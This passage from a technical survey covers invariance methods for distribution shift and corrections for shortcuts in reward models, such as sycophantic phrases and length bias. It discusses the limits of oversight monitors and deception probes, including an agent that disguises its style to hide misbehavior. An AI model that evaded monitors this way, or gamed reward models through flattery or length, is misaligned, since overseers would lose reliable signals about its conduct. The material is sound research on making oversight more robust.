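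Galstyan and colleagues expected IRM to apply, at least in theory. But each color appeared with only one digit across all the training environments, so a rule that predicts the digit from its color was always right. That rule satisfies IRM's constraint just as well as a rule based on the digit's shape. The failure is therefore probably better explained by the environments than by causal direction.

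Galstyan and colleagues had more success with a method that is given each image's color. It penalizes statistical dependence between the representation and the color among images with the same label, much like the conditional penalty of Veitch and colleagues. On three digits, one version classified about 96 percent of the images correctly even after the training colors had switched digits. However, Galstyan and colleagues found this version by checking accuracy on images in new colors. The version with the highest accuracy on images in familiar colors classified all of those correctly but only 34 percent of the images with switched colors, about as good as guessing.

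### Natural images and the choice of settings

In every comparison of invariance methods, settings such as the weight of the invariance penalty are hard to choose, because accuracy on the training environments is a poor guide to them. Labeled data from the test environment would be a better guide, but developers rarely have it before deployment. Holding out a whole training environment helps only if it differs from the others in the way that the deployment environment will.

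*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2021), by Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz, criticized the field for evaluating each new method with different datasets, networks and selection rules. It introduced DomainBed, a common framework with seven existing datasets. A typical experiment trains on all but one of a dataset's environments and tests on the one left out. Its ERM baseline had a higher average accuracy than the best published methods of the time, even against the best competitor for each dataset. Some margins were tiny, such as ERM's 95.9 percent against its competitor's 95.3 percent for one of the angles in a test on rotated digits.

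DomainBed also restricted selection on test data by limiting the number of candidate settings. Adragna, Creager and colleagues report in *Fairness and Robustness in Invariant Learning* that the Colored MNIST experiment also used test data to select settings. IRM's 66.9 percent is therefore an estimate of its accuracy when it is tuned using labels from the test environment.

In 2021, Pang Wei Koh and colleagues published WILDS, a collection of datasets with shifts that arise in practice. One contains tissue slides from different hospitals, and another satellite images from different years and regions. Carvalho, Zhang and colleagues (2023) write in *Invariant Anomaly Detection under Distribution Shifts* that the WILDS results showed that IRM tends to falter under real-world shifts.

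Later benchmarks qualified these results without reversing them. *OoD-Bench* (2022) sorted datasets into two groups by their main type of shift and found that methods with strengths in one group had limitations in the other. Averaging over many datasets can therefore hide a method's success on one kind of shift. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2024) questioned starting from networks pretrained on large labeled image collections, because those collections may include images much like those in the test environment, which then isn't really new to the network. The paper recommends training from scratch or pretraining without labels, and using several test environments. Probes face a similar problem, since the language model whose activations they read may have been trained on the benchmark's texts.

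### Label noise as an explanation

*Understanding Domain Generalization* (Qiao and Low, 2024) links IRM's success on Colored MNIST to the 25 percent of labels that are wrong. Without these errors, shape would predict the training labels perfectly and color would predict only 85 percent of them, so ERM would gain little by using color. In the paper's experiments, ERM was competitive with IRM when the labels had almost no noise, but fell far behind as the noise increased.

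Noise can make ERM prefer a spurious feature even when the invariant one is more accurate. A large model can fit its training data completely by memorizing individual examples. Suppose there are n examples, a spurious feature matches the true label in a share γ of them, and a share η of the labels is then flipped at random. A classifier based on the invariant feature has to memorize the nη examples with wrong labels. A classifier based on the spurious feature has to memorize every example in which that feature disagrees with the given label, which comes to n(1 − γ)(1 − η) + nγη. The difference between the two numbers is

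n(1 − γ)(1 − 2η)

With 1,000 examples and γ = 0.99, a classifier that relies on the spurious feature must memorize 10 extra examples when the labels have no noise, but only 5 when a quarter of them are wrong. Gradient descent tends toward the solution with the smallest weights, and memorizing examples requires larger weights. Qiao and Low prove for linear classifiers that the solution based on the spurious feature has smaller weights overall if the weights on the feature itself are small enough to offset the extra memorization. Label noise makes this condition easier to meet, and more data makes it harder.

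IRMv1 hinders memorization. For a single example, its gradient equals the ordinary gradient multiplied by a factor that depends on the current prediction. With a penalty weight of 10, this factor is negative when the predicted probability of the given label is between about 53 and 75 percent, so training lowers that probability instead of raising it. ERM does not have this effect, and in a longer training run on Colored MNIST it memorized many of the wrong labels.

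This advantage did not extend to natural images. Qiao and Low used the DomainBed framework to test 20 candidate settings with three repetitions, and used some test data to choose among the settings. The table gives percent accuracy on environments left out of training, at two levels of added label noise. PACS contains photographs and drawings of the same kinds of objects, and TerraIncognita contains pictures from wildlife cameras at different sites.

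| Dataset | ERM, 10% noise | IRM, 10% noise | ERM, 25% noise | IRM, 25% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 82.0 | 80.4 | 74.5 | 71.0 |
| VLCS | 75.0 | 74.6 | 71.9 | 70.3 |
| OfficeHome | 62.2 | 61.2 | 54.9 | 53.9 |
| TerraIncognita | 52.1 | 48.3 | 48.5 | 44.4 |

IRM scored lower than ERM in all eight comparisons, though some of the differences are within the margin of error. Mixup, a simple technique that trains on blends of pairs of examples, matched or beat ERM in all eight. Results were similar on a dataset of birds in which the background is a known spurious feature. On the worst-performing combination of bird and background, ERM reached 86.7 percent and IRM 87.0 percent without added noise. With 10 percent noise, ERM reached 61.4 percent and IRM 58.8 percent.

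Qiao and Low suggest several reasons. Networks that start from good pretrained features need fewer training steps, so they have less time to memorize errors. In natural images, the spurious feature may also be no easier to learn than the real one, whereas in Colored MNIST color is much easier to learn than shape. Finally, the training environments may be too similar: in two of their datasets, the strength of the spurious correlation differed by less than 2 percentage points between environments, compared with 10 in Colored MNIST.

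Oversight labels are often noisy because graders disagree and make mistakes. By this account, noise alone is no reason to prefer IRM. The data would also need a spurious feature that is easy to learn and varies noticeably between environments. Qiao and Low add that some adversarial attacks might create such conditions.

### Causal features in tabular data

Tables of named features, such as a person's age and education, allow a more direct test of the idea that causes make reliable predictors than images do, because with images nobody can check whether a method has found the causes of the label. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, ran this test on 16 classification tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, each with one or more environments for training and another for testing.

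They sorted the features of each task using published research, government sources and advice from a medical practitioner. They counted a feature as causal only if it almost certainly affects the target and it is hard to argue that the target affects the feature. A wider group, the arguably causal features, also included features that may be both a cause and an effect of the target and features that plausibly affect it. In five tasks, they also identified anticausal features, which the target almost certainly affects.

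In the diabetes task, the environments differ by race. Of the 25 features, Nastl and Hardt classified four as causal: education, former smoking, sex and marital status. The arguably causal group has 17 features, including obesity and diet, since a diagnosis can also change how people eat. High blood pressure and heart disease are among the six anticausal features.

For each group of features, they trained a range of models, from decision-tree ensembles to neural networks, and tuned each one on validation data from the training environments. The main results come from about 42,000 trained models. In all 16 tasks, the models that used every feature had the highest accuracy, or matched it within the margin of error, in both the training and test environments. Models that used the arguably causal features came next, ahead of those that used only the strictly causal ones. In seven tasks, models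 with only the causal features did little more than predict the more common label.

In seven tasks, the causal models lost significantly more accuracy than the models with all features when they moved to a new environment, although one might expect them to lose less, even if they start lower. They lost less in only one task, hospital mortality, where they predicted the majority outcome. Adding anticausal features to the causal features improved accuracy in the test environment in all five tasks. This was surprising because, on their own, the anticausal features did no better than a constant prediction in the training environments, and in two of the five tasks they did extremely badly in the test environment.

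Automatic methods did not do better than expert judgment. IRM and four related methods could run on the eight tasks with enough training environments, and none beat ordinary models that used the arguably causal features. ICP identified at least one causal parent in only one of six tasks.

Nastl and Hardt also checked whether mistakes in how they sorted the features could explain the result. They removed causal features one at a time and tested 500 random subsets of the features in each task. In 15 tasks, no subset significantly outperformed the full set. The exception was a task that predicts whether a student will answer a question correctly, where some subsets did better in the new environment. All of these subsets lacked the feature that records which skill the question tests. That skill is clearly a cause of the outcome, so leaving out a cause made the model more reliable here.

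They do not claim to have refuted the theory, whose guarantee covers only the worst case and assumes that the dataset includes all direct causes of the target. They also point out that if environments are reweightings of one another, the best classifier in one can be the best in all of them. This holds when the weights depend only on the features, because P(Y | X) then stays the same. A flexible model with all the features can come close to this classifier.

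### The reply about unstable causes

*A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (Machlanski, Riley and colleagues, 2025) examines the three tasks with the largest gaps between causal models and models with all features. Nastl and Hardt had plotted how much each feature's relation to the target changed between environments. Nastl and Hardt had classified many of the features with the largest changes as causal or arguably causal, including place of birth and race for income, and age and difficulties with memory and eyesight for public health coverage. Many non-causal features had changed little or not at all, so a model with all the features could rely on them.

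Machlanski and colleagues conclude that the causal labels were wrong or that unmeasured variables influenced both the features and the target. If the plots treat each feature separately, there may be another explanation. The relation between place of birth and income can change because people from the same place have different levels of education in the two environments, even if the joint effect of place of birth and education on income is constant.

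The reply also includes a simulation with the equation

y = ax + s(b·r) + noise

where x is the feature treated as causal, r is a group of features treated as non-causal, and s controls whether their relation to y changes. In training, s = 1. The model with all features did better when s was still 1 in the test, and the model with only x did better when s was −1.

Suppose that x and r are independent, the noise has variance 1, and b·r has mean zero and variance B. With unlimited training data, the mean squared error is 1 + s²B for the model with only x and 1 + (1 − s)²B for the model with all features. At s = −1, the errors are 1 + B and 1 + 4B. They are equal at s = 1/2, so the unstable features remain worth using until they have lost half of their original effect.

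The simulation supports using stable features more than it supports using causal ones. In a structural equation model, r would count as a direct cause of y because it appears on the right-hand side of the equation for y, but its effect changes. The two sides therefore disagree less than they seem to. Nastl and Hardt found that expert knowledge of causes did not identify the features that would transfer, and Machlanski and colleagues criticize them for not first checking whether the features were stable. Both results are reasons not to include a feature in an oversight signal merely because it sounds like a cause of harm, without data on its stability.

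### Whether benchmarks contain harmful shifts

ERM's good results would mean little if the benchmarks never made spurious features misleading. *Spawrious* (2023) raised this problem for several popular datasets. In the WILDS satellite data, for example, the test images are from later years than the training images, but the correlations in the training data do not reverse. Other datasets contain a clear spurious correlation but no new environment at test time.

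Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, developed a test of whether a benchmark can reveal reliance on spurious features. On many benchmarks, models with higher accuracy in the training environments also have higher accuracy in new ones, a pattern called accuracy on the line. This pattern should break down if a spurious feature raises accuracy in training and lowers it in the test. Salaudeen and colleagues derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal reliance on such features, and show that accuracy on the line disappears when these conditions hold. Most of the leading datasets they audited still showed the pattern. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) reports that the audit included datasets from DomainBed and WILDS.

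Colored MNIST illustrates the argument. At a test flip rate of 0.15, models that rely more on color would be more accurate in both training and testing, so a researcher might conclude that spurious features are harmless. At 0.9, the models with the best training accuracy would have the worst test accuracy. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* also argues that whether causal representations can be judged by their performance in new environments depends on how non-causal correlations behave.

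Average accuracy can hide subsets of a test set on which models with higher training accuracy do worse. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched widely used benchmarks for such subsets. They found subsets with a coherent meaning, some containing more than half of the test set. Such a search will turn up some subsets by chance, so their size and coherence are more informative than their existence.

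Invariance methods might not outperform ERM even on better benchmarks. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) added artificial spurious correlations to medical data and reversed them in the test environment. The methods outperformed ERM significantly only when the correlation was so strong that ERM relied on it completely and did worse than chance. Even then, they performed poorly compared with an ideal model that ignored the spurious feature.

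A benchmark without reversals can also be realistic. If correlations in an application weaken over time but rarely reverse, ERM may well be the right choice there. The audit shows that we can learn little from existing benchmarks about applications where correlations do reverse. Stanford HAI describes one in medicine, where a model learned to recognize collapsed lungs from chest tubes, which doctors insert only after the diagnosis. Such a model would miss the untreated patients who most need to be found. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues recommend using natural interventions, such as a pandemic, to build tests for such applications.

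### Toxic comments

The toxicity study by Adragna and colleagues is closer to oversight because it tests IRM on a text classifier for content moderation. They used Civil Comments, about two million comments on news articles that annotators rated for toxicity. About 450,000 of the comments are also annotated for the demographic groups they mention. In the original data, about 28 percent of comments that mention Black people are labeled toxic, compared with 11 percent of all comments. A classifier could therefore learn to treat the mention of a group as a sign of toxicity.

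Adragna and colleagues selected comments so that this feature behaved like color in Colored MNIST. Mention of the group disagreed with the toxicity label for 20 percent of comments in one training environment, 10 percent in the other, and 90 percent in the test environment. In every environment, half the comments were toxic and half mentioned the group. A pretrained language model turned each comment into a vector, and a logistic regression classified the vectors, so the classifier had the same form as a linear probe. The table gives accuracy in percent for four separate experiments.

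| Group mentioned | ERM, training | IRM, training | ERM, test | IRM, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 85.3 | 80.6 | 48.2 | 58.1 |
| Muslim | 84.7 | 81.1 | 48.6 | 57.0 |
| LGBTQ | 84.4 | 78.7 | 55.7 | 60.5 |
| Neurodiverse | 83.0 | 80.3 | 63.0 | 62.5 |

IRM was 5 to 10 points better than ERM in three of the four test environments. It also reduced the difference in error rates between comments that mention the group and those that don't. For comments about Black people, the average difference fell from 49.6 to 29.8 percentage points. But IRM's accuracy on balanced data was about 60 percent, which is too low for most uses. Adragna and colleagues estimate that a fully invariant classifier could have reached 80 percent.

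To test whether invariance caused the improvement, the researchers gave both classifiers an extra input indicating whether the comment mentioned the group. ERM's test accuracy fell by 8 to 16 points, while IRM's fell by 2 to 6. IRM therefore still depended on the spurious feature, but less than ERM did.

Adragna and colleagues then looked for the feature that IRM was using instead. They represented each comment by the sum of its word vectors in one experiment and by the average in another. The sum grows with the number of words, so it carries information about length that the average lacks. With sums, IRM reached 62.3 percent accuracy in the test environment. With averages, its accuracy fell to 50 percent in both training and test, no better than guessing. They infer that IRM relied on comment length, which happened to have a stable relation to toxicity in these environments.

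The inference is indirect. Averaged word vectors probably contain other stable signs of toxicity, such as insults, and failed training could also produce a score of exactly 50 percent. If the inference is right, though, IRM replaced one shortcut with another, text length, which was stable across the environments but would be a poor guide on a platform with a strict character limit.

The test accuracies are also optimistic because Adragna and colleagues chose each method's settings partly by test accuracy, which a developer without labels from deployment could not measure. They tried 50 settings for each method, removed those that overfitted, and chose among the rest by combined accuracy on the training and test environments.

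### Anomaly detection

An anomaly detector learns only from normal cases and flags whatever looks different. This makes it attractive for catching rare or unknown kinds of misbehavior, since it needs no examples of them. But normal cases can also look different in a new environment. Carvalho and colleagues give the example of a bank fraud detector that has learned that normal transactions take place during business hours. It would flag honest customers who are active at night and might miss a fraud at noon.

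Their method adds a one-sided version of Veitch and colleagues' conditional penalty when training an existing detector. The penalty compares only the representations of normal cases from different environments, because the training data contain no anomalies.

Carvalho and colleagues added the penalty to six detectors and repeated each experiment five times. One task was to find tumors in tissue slides from five hospitals, after training on normal tissue from two or three of them. On slides from the remaining hospitals, the penalty raised AUROC by 2 to 8 percent. In another task, water birds were normal and land birds were the anomalies. The training set had 3,498 pictures with land in the background and only 184 with water, and every test picture had water in the background. The penalty raised AUROC on this test by 5 to 15 percent, and the detectors performed nearly as well as they had on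 familiar backgrounds.

These gains are more consistent than those IRM achieved on natural images. One difference is that the penalty targets the distribution of the representation given the label, which suits anticausal prediction. The tasks and baselines also differ, so the comparison isn't direct. A moderate penalty weight worked best, while a very high weight can make the detector map all inputs to nearly the same representation.

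For a monitor trained on normal agent logs, the penalty can stabilize the false alarm rate but not the detection rate, because misbehavior may look different in each environment. Carvalho and colleagues conjecture that training on normal cases is enough when a case's being anomalous does not affect the style features that vary with the environment. An agent that changes its style to hide misbehavior would violate this condition. The method also requires a label for the environment each training example came from.

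### Testing a monitor

A developer who suspects a particular shortcut can build a test set that reverses the correlation behind it. For a deception probe trained on role-play, the test set would contain honest answers given in a persona and lies told without one. A large drop in AUROC would be strong evidence that the probe relies on the persona. A small drop would make that unlikely, but the probe could still depend on length or on another feature that the test left unchanged. The test also would not measure how often personas and honesty occur together in deployment, which determines whether the shortcut does more harm than good there.

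The share of positives should also vary between environments. In Colored MNIST and in the toxicity experiments, it is about one half throughout. Arjovsky and colleagues acknowledge that methods that match P(signal | Y) across environments could in principle solve Colored MNIST as well as IRM, which matches P(Y | signal). A developer cannot use such a benchmark to determine which kind of invariance a monitor has, and the difference matters when the base rate changes.

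For claims about new environments, the sample size is the number of environments rather than the number of examples. If a monitor performs well in all of 10 test environments, drawn at random from the kind it will meet in deployment, the developer can conclude with 95 percent confidence only that it fails in fewer than 26 percent of such environments. Lowering that limit to 5 percent takes 59 environments without a failure. Most of the datasets above have far fewer environments, and these were not drawn at random from the settings in which AI agents work.

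Developers should report results for each environment separately. In *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations*, Salaudeen and Koyejo (2022) found that average accuracy can hide poor performance in the worst environment. Their method was only competitive with others on average but had better worst-case accuracy. They also selected models by how well the learned representations satisfied conditional independence, which worked better than standard validation and required no labels from the test environment. Developers who have some labeled deployment data can use part of it to choose settings, but should keep at least one whole environment out of training and selection for the final test.

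## Controlled experiments on reward models

A reward model resembles a text classifier, but it learns from comparisons between responses instead of labels on single texts. This makes shortcuts easy to study, because a researcher can add a phrase to most of the preferred responses, train on the altered pairs, and check whether the model scores responses higher when they contain the phrase.

### How a shortcut enters the scores

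Each training example has a prompt x, a response y₁ that a rater preferred, and a response y₂ that the rater rejected. Training adjusts the reward model r to minimize the average of

−log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t))

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the Bradley–Terry formula gives to the rater's choice. It is 0.69 if the two responses score equally, 0.13 if the preferred response scores two points higher, and 2.13 if it scores two points lower. Each training step raises the score of the preferred response relative to the other, and the step is larger when the model gave the rater's choice a low probability.

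The loss depends only on the difference between the two responses' scores. Adding ten points to the score of every response to one prompt would not change it, so training does not determine the overall level of scores for each prompt. The model can also lower the loss by using any feature that is more common in preferred responses, whether or not raters care about it.

Suppose exactly one response in each pair opens with "Yes, you are right," and raters prefer that response in 80 percent of pairs. A reward model whose only input was the presence of this phrase would score that response b points higher, where σ(b) = 0.8, so b is about 1.4. More data of the same kind would make the estimate of b more precise but would not reduce it.

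Real preference data contain similar patterns. *Reward Bias Substitution*, a 2026 paper on the side effects of correcting single biases, reviews evidence that longer responses are over-represented among preferred ones, that human annotators systematically reward sycophancy, and that reward models have favored length independently of content since the first language model applications. Replacing the reward model with a checklist doesn't necessarily help. In one experiment that the paper cites, criteria requiring something to be present made up 90.2 percent of the checklist's weight, and longer responses to the same prompt tended to meet more of them.

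### Penalizing dependence on a named attribute

*Beyond Reward Hacking*, published in January 2025, adds an independence penalty to the Bradley–Terry loss. The developer names a spurious attribute Z, such as length, and sorts the responses into bins by its value. The training objective is

preference loss + λ · Σ MMD(scores in bin m, scores in bin m′)

where the sum runs over all pairs of bins and MMD is the maximum mean discrepancy, the distance between distributions that Veitch and colleagues also used. The unconditional version compares all the responses in each bin. The conditional version compares preferred responses with each other and rejected responses with each other.

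The sycophancy experiment used prompts in which a user suggests an answer but expresses doubt. The researchers put "Yes, you are right." before the preferred response in 80 percent of pairs and before the rejected one in the rest. They trained reward models on these pairs, used each to tune Llama 3 8B with reinforcement learning, and sampled 50 responses to each test prompt. With the ordinary reward model, the phrase appeared in all 50 responses to 92.67 percent of prompts. The unconditional penalty reduced that share to 62.64 percent and the conditional penalty to 19.78 percent.

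The conditional penalty fits this experiment better because the researchers added the phrase after the labels were fixed. As in the earlier example of personas and deception, the unconditional penalty would count against even a perfect model, because preferred responses contain the phrase more often.

The suggested answer in the prompt template is always correct, so the reply "Yes, you are right" is always true. The experiment shows that the penalty can suppress a stock phrase, but it doesn't test whether the penalty stops a model from agreeing with a user who is wrong.

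In another experiment, the researchers turned product and film reviews into preference pairs. Each pair had a prompt to classify a review's sentiment, and the preferred response was the correct label. They filtered the training data so that every positive review mentioned a particular concept, such as food. The table gives accuracy in percent on reviews that mention the concept, followed by the average size of the bias the concept causes. Each figure is an average over three concepts.

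| Dataset | Accuracy, no penalty | Accuracy, unconditional | Accuracy, conditional | Bias, no penalty | Bias, unconditional | Bias, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 70.1 | 97.7 | 98.6 | 13.9 | 3.8 | 0.6 |
| IMDB | 73.9 | 88.0 | 57.6 | 18.2 | 11.7 | 6.2 |
| Amazon shoes | 67.0 | 65.3 | 82.4 | 9.9 | 2.3 | 1.8 |

Both penalties reduced the bias on all three datasets. But the conditional penalty lowered accuracy on IMDB by 16 points, to not much better than chance, and the unconditional one did not improve accuracy on the shoe reviews. The researchers leave this trade-off to future work, so a developer would have to test both penalties on data where the concept and the label are no longer linked.

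A test of demographic bias required the developer to list many attributes. The researchers grouped demographic terms into 60 bins, found 35,567 conversations containing them, and trained on 90 percent of these. On a benchmark of decisions about people of different ages, races and genders, the average discrimination score fell from 0.121 with the ordinary reward model to 0.084 with the conditional penalty and 0.058 with the unconditional one. The general quality of responses changed little.

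The length experiments used models tuned on the Alpaca dataset. Both penalties led to higher win rates against the starting model than an ordinary reward model combined with a length penalty. Reward models trained with a larger λ placed shorter responses higher when ranking 50 responses to the same prompt. This confirms that λ controls the preference for length, but it doesn't show which value of λ is right.

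### When longer answers really are better

The unconditional penalty relies on the assumption that the content that raters should care about is independent of Z. Suppose Z is length, half of all responses are long, and 60 percent of the long ones are good, compared with 40 percent of the short ones. A perfect reward model gives 1 to good responses and 0 to bad ones, so its scores depend on length. A model that gives only scores of 0 and 1 can bring the penalty to zero only by giving a 1 to the same share of long and short responses, so it must score at least 10 percent of all responses incorrectly.

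Comparing only responses of equal quality would solve this problem, but the conditional penalty compares responses that raters gave the same label. If raters favor length, the long responses they rejected were probably especially bad and the short ones they preferred especially good. Quality then depends on length among responses with the same label, so a perfect reward model incurs this penalty too.

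*Beyond Reward Hacking* does not analyze the case where length contributes to quality. In a footnote, it defines "true" causality as what the user believes to be true, which leaves the developer to decide whether length contributes to quality.

Experiments with other corrections suggest the problem is real. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites 2025 results by Bu and colleagues on two of them. One balances the lengths of preferred and rejected responses in the training data, and the other splits the reward into separate outputs for quality and length. Both weakened the link between reward and length, but they also lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators favored the longer response.

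Correcting a bias in a reward model can also create the opposite bias. *One Bias After Another* (2026) compares short and verbose versions of correct answers and finds statistically significant length biases in every reward model tested, though not always in the same direction. An older model performed at chance on the original answers but usually preferred the correct answer when it was made verbose. Some newer models, trained on data curated to remove a preference for verbosity, preferred concise wrong answers to correct ones.

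A less drastic approach is to estimate how much reward the model gives for each length. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) fits a curve, whereas earlier corrections assumed a straight line or no particular form. A curve can allow extra words to matter more in a short answer than in a long one. The method improved results on several benchmarks, both when the reward model selected among sampled responses and when it labeled data for further training. But the fit alone cannot show how much of the reward associated with length the longer answers deserve.

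All these methods require a developer to know the shortcut. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) covers length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold text, and measures each with a simple count. A bias toward bulleted lists or confident phrasing would need its own measure.

### Changing the content instead of the style

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) uses a causal graph that divides an answer's attributes into causal ones, such as factual accuracy and relevance, and spurious ones, such as length and formatting. In this graph, the true reward depends only on the question and the causal attributes. The paper's method, CROME, prompts a language model to list the causal attributes, so the spurious ones don't have to be named. It then creates two kinds of training pairs.

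In a causal pair, the language model rewrites an answer to make one causal attribute better or worse. For instance, it might remove a key fact from an explanation of how vaccines work, and the original then counts as the preferred answer. A neutral pair combines two existing answers with an unrelated question, such as one about tax law. Neither answer is relevant any more, so the pair counts as a tie. CROME keeps the new pairs on which an ordinary reward model is wrong or unsure. With Δ as the difference between the two scores, the loss is

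−Σ log σ(Δ) over original and causal pairs − (λ/2) · Σ [log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)] over neutral pairs

The second term is lowest when both answers get the same score. Srivastava and colleagues set λ to 1.

The experiments compared CROME with ordinary training and with RRM, an earlier method that adds pairs containing responses to other prompts. All three used the UltraFeedback preference dataset for training. The tests were held-out UltraFeedback data, RewardBench (a standard benchmark of response pairs with known answers) and reWordBench, which edits such pairs without changing which response is better. The table gives accuracy in percent for Gemma 2 9B. A pairwise model reads both responses together, while a Bradley–Terry model scores each one separately.

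| Type of model | Training | UltraFeedback | RewardBench | reWordBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise | ordinary | 74.6 | 81.2 | 60.0 |
| Pairwise | RRM | 75.2 | 82.5 | 64.7 |
| Pairwise | CROME | 74.0 | 87.8 | 72.7 |
| Bradley–Terry | ordinary | 74.6 | 79.1 | 61.5 |
| Bradley–Terry | RRM | 74.8 | 83.5 | 65.7 |
| Bradley–Terry | CROME | 74.0 | 85.5 | 69.8 |

CROME was slightly less accurate on familiar data and more accurate on new data, as we would expect from a model that relies less on shortcuts. In the Bradley–Terry setting, it beat RRM by 11 points on safety comparisons but was 3 points worse on difficult chat comparisons. Srivastava and colleagues also measured the relative fall in accuracy from RewardBench to reWordBench, which was 19.8 percent for the pairwise CROME model and 21.5 percent for RRM. CROME was more accurate on both benchmarks but, by this measure, only a little less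 sensitive to the edits.

Part of the improvement may come from Gemini 2.0 Flash, the language model that wrote the new pairs, because the reward model learns from Gemini's judgments of quality. When the weaker Gemma 3 27B wrote the pairs instead, CROME's lead over RRM on reWordBench shrank from 8.0 to 3.2 points. Srivastava and colleagues take the remaining lead as a sign that the causal method itself contributes.

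Unlike an independence penalty, CROME still allows length to correlate with high scores when longer answers contain more relevant facts. Adding a missing fact makes an answer both better and longer, so a causal pair could teach the reward model to reward length itself. The neutral pairs are meant to prevent this by giving the longer answer no credit when the question makes its extra content useless.

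But a flexible model might fit the neutral pairs by learning to ignore everything when the question is unrelated, while keeping its preference for length when the question is relevant. The theory does not establish whether this happens. It assumes yes-or-no attributes, perfect rewrites, and spurious attributes that are not effects of causal ones. The last assumption excludes length that results from added facts. Under these assumptions, the error grows only logarithmically with the number of spurious attributes.

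Srivastava and colleagues also tried neutral pairs that keep the original question. They rewrote the rejected answer to match the preferred answer's content while keeping its own style. These pairs gave the best results on reWordBench, while pairs with unrelated questions worked best on RewardBench. The researchers list generalization to entirely new kinds of shortcuts as an open question.

### Splitting the representation

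*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) tries to separate causal attributes from spurious ones without naming either. Its method, CausalRM, encodes the language model's internal vector for a prompt and response as two shorter vectors, z_c with 128 dimensions and z_n with 512. The reward depends only on z_c. In the intended causal graph, z_c holds whatever determines the reward, and z_n holds the rest, such as length and stock phrases.

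The training objective adds four terms to the preference loss. Two limit how much information z_c and z_n carry. A third penalizes errors in reconstructing the original vector from both parts. The fourth uses an adversary, a small extra network trained to predict the rater's choice from z_n. The encoder is trained to make these predictions fail, so that z_n carries less information about preferences.

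This objective doesn't clearly separate real quality from shortcuts. If raters favored longer answers in the training data, length predicts their choices, so the adversary pushes the encoder to remove length from z_n. The loss doesn't prevent length from entering z_c, where it would help predict preferences. The limit on the information in z_c discourages useless detail, but length is useful for fitting biased labels.

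The paper proves that z_c can recover the true causes of the reward, up to an invertible transformation. The proof assumes that there are several environments that differ only in the spurious factors, and that z_c has the same distribution in all of them. The training loss does not use environments, so it does not enforce the second condition. This matters because, as Lin and colleagues showed, pooled data alone cannot determine which feature is invariant.

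The experimental results are nevertheless good. In one test, the researchers put "Sure, here is the response:" before 80 percent of preferred responses and 20 percent of rejected ones in the training data. In the test data, 30 percent of each kind had the prefix, so it did not indicate which response was preferred. They also reran the independence penalty and ODIN, which separates quality from length, after specifying which attribute both methods should remove. The table gives accuracy in percent. The mathematics columns come from a separate experiment in which length was the specified attribute.

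| Reward model | Mathematics, familiar | Mathematics, new datasets | Dialogue with prefix, familiar | Dialogue with prefix, new datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 67.9 | 83.0 | 59.2 | 53.9 |
| ODIN | 68.8 | 83.2 | 66.7 | 57.5 |
| Independence penalty | 69.3 | 83.6 | 67.1 | 57.9 |
| CausalRM | 70.1 | 85.6 | 70.6 | 61.2 |

On familiar dialogue data, the prefix reduced the ordinary model's accuracy by 11.4 points and CausalRM's by 1.7, compared with training and testing without it. The rerun is also the closest thing to an independent replication of the January 2025 penalty, because a different team used a different language model and different data. The penalty recovered 7.9 of the 11.4 lost points and improved results on mathematics by about 1 point. These figures may understate its benefit, since the team was using it as a baseline for a competing method and had less reason to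 tune it well.

The mathematics experiment also measured how much average reward varied with length among correct solutions. The standard deviation across length groups was 0.03 for CausalRM, 0.09 for the independence penalty and 0.12 for ODIN. Several comparison models gave lower scores to longer solutions, the opposite of the usual bias in dialogue, so a fixed deduction for length would have made them worse.

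Removing the adversary raised CausalRM's standard deviation to 0.13, and using one vector instead of two raised it to 0.14. The adversary therefore helps in practice, even though the loss does not guarantee the intended split. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) first isolates hidden variables free of the bias, then trains the reward model only on those. Its tests use synthetic and text data.

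Tuning a language model on mathematics with each reward model gave less clear-cut results. Accuracy on new datasets was 83.1 percent with the ordinary reward model, 88.5 percent with GoalRM, and 89.6 percent with CausalRM. GoalRM is an earlier method that does not separate causal from spurious factors, so most of the gain over the ordinary reward model was possible without the causal design.

### Groups of prompts as environments

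None of the methods above compares environments, as ICP and IRM do. *Improving Generalization of Alignment with Human Preferences through Group Invariant Learning* (Zheng, Shen and colleagues, 2023) was an early application of that idea to preference training. It leaves the reward model unchanged and alters how the policy learns from it. As in EIIL, the groups are not given in advance, so a classifier divides the policy's responses into two groups whose average rewards differ as much as possible. The policy then trains to earn a high reward with a small difference between the groups. The method also relaxes the harder group's penalty for drifting from the original model.

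In tests with Llama 2 7B, GPT-4 compared the new method's responses with those from standard reinforcement learning with a drift penalty. On harmful prompts, the new method won 40.4 percent of comparisons and lost 25.9 percent. On requests for help, it won 29.5 percent and lost 6.7 percent, and the rest were ties. Human judges gave similar results. Without the group penalty, wins and losses on harmful prompts were almost equal, at 31.1 and 30.1 percent, so the group penalty produced most of the gain there. The method also did well on prompts from datasets that the policy had not trained on.

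These results support balancing easy and hard prompts, but they provide little evidence about spurious features. The classifier found one group where reward rose quickly and another where it rose slowly. Equal average reward in both groups does not mean the reward has the same relation to quality in both. Because Bradley–Terry training does not determine the overall level of scores for each prompt, a difference in average reward between two sets of prompts need not mean that the policy performs worse on one of them.

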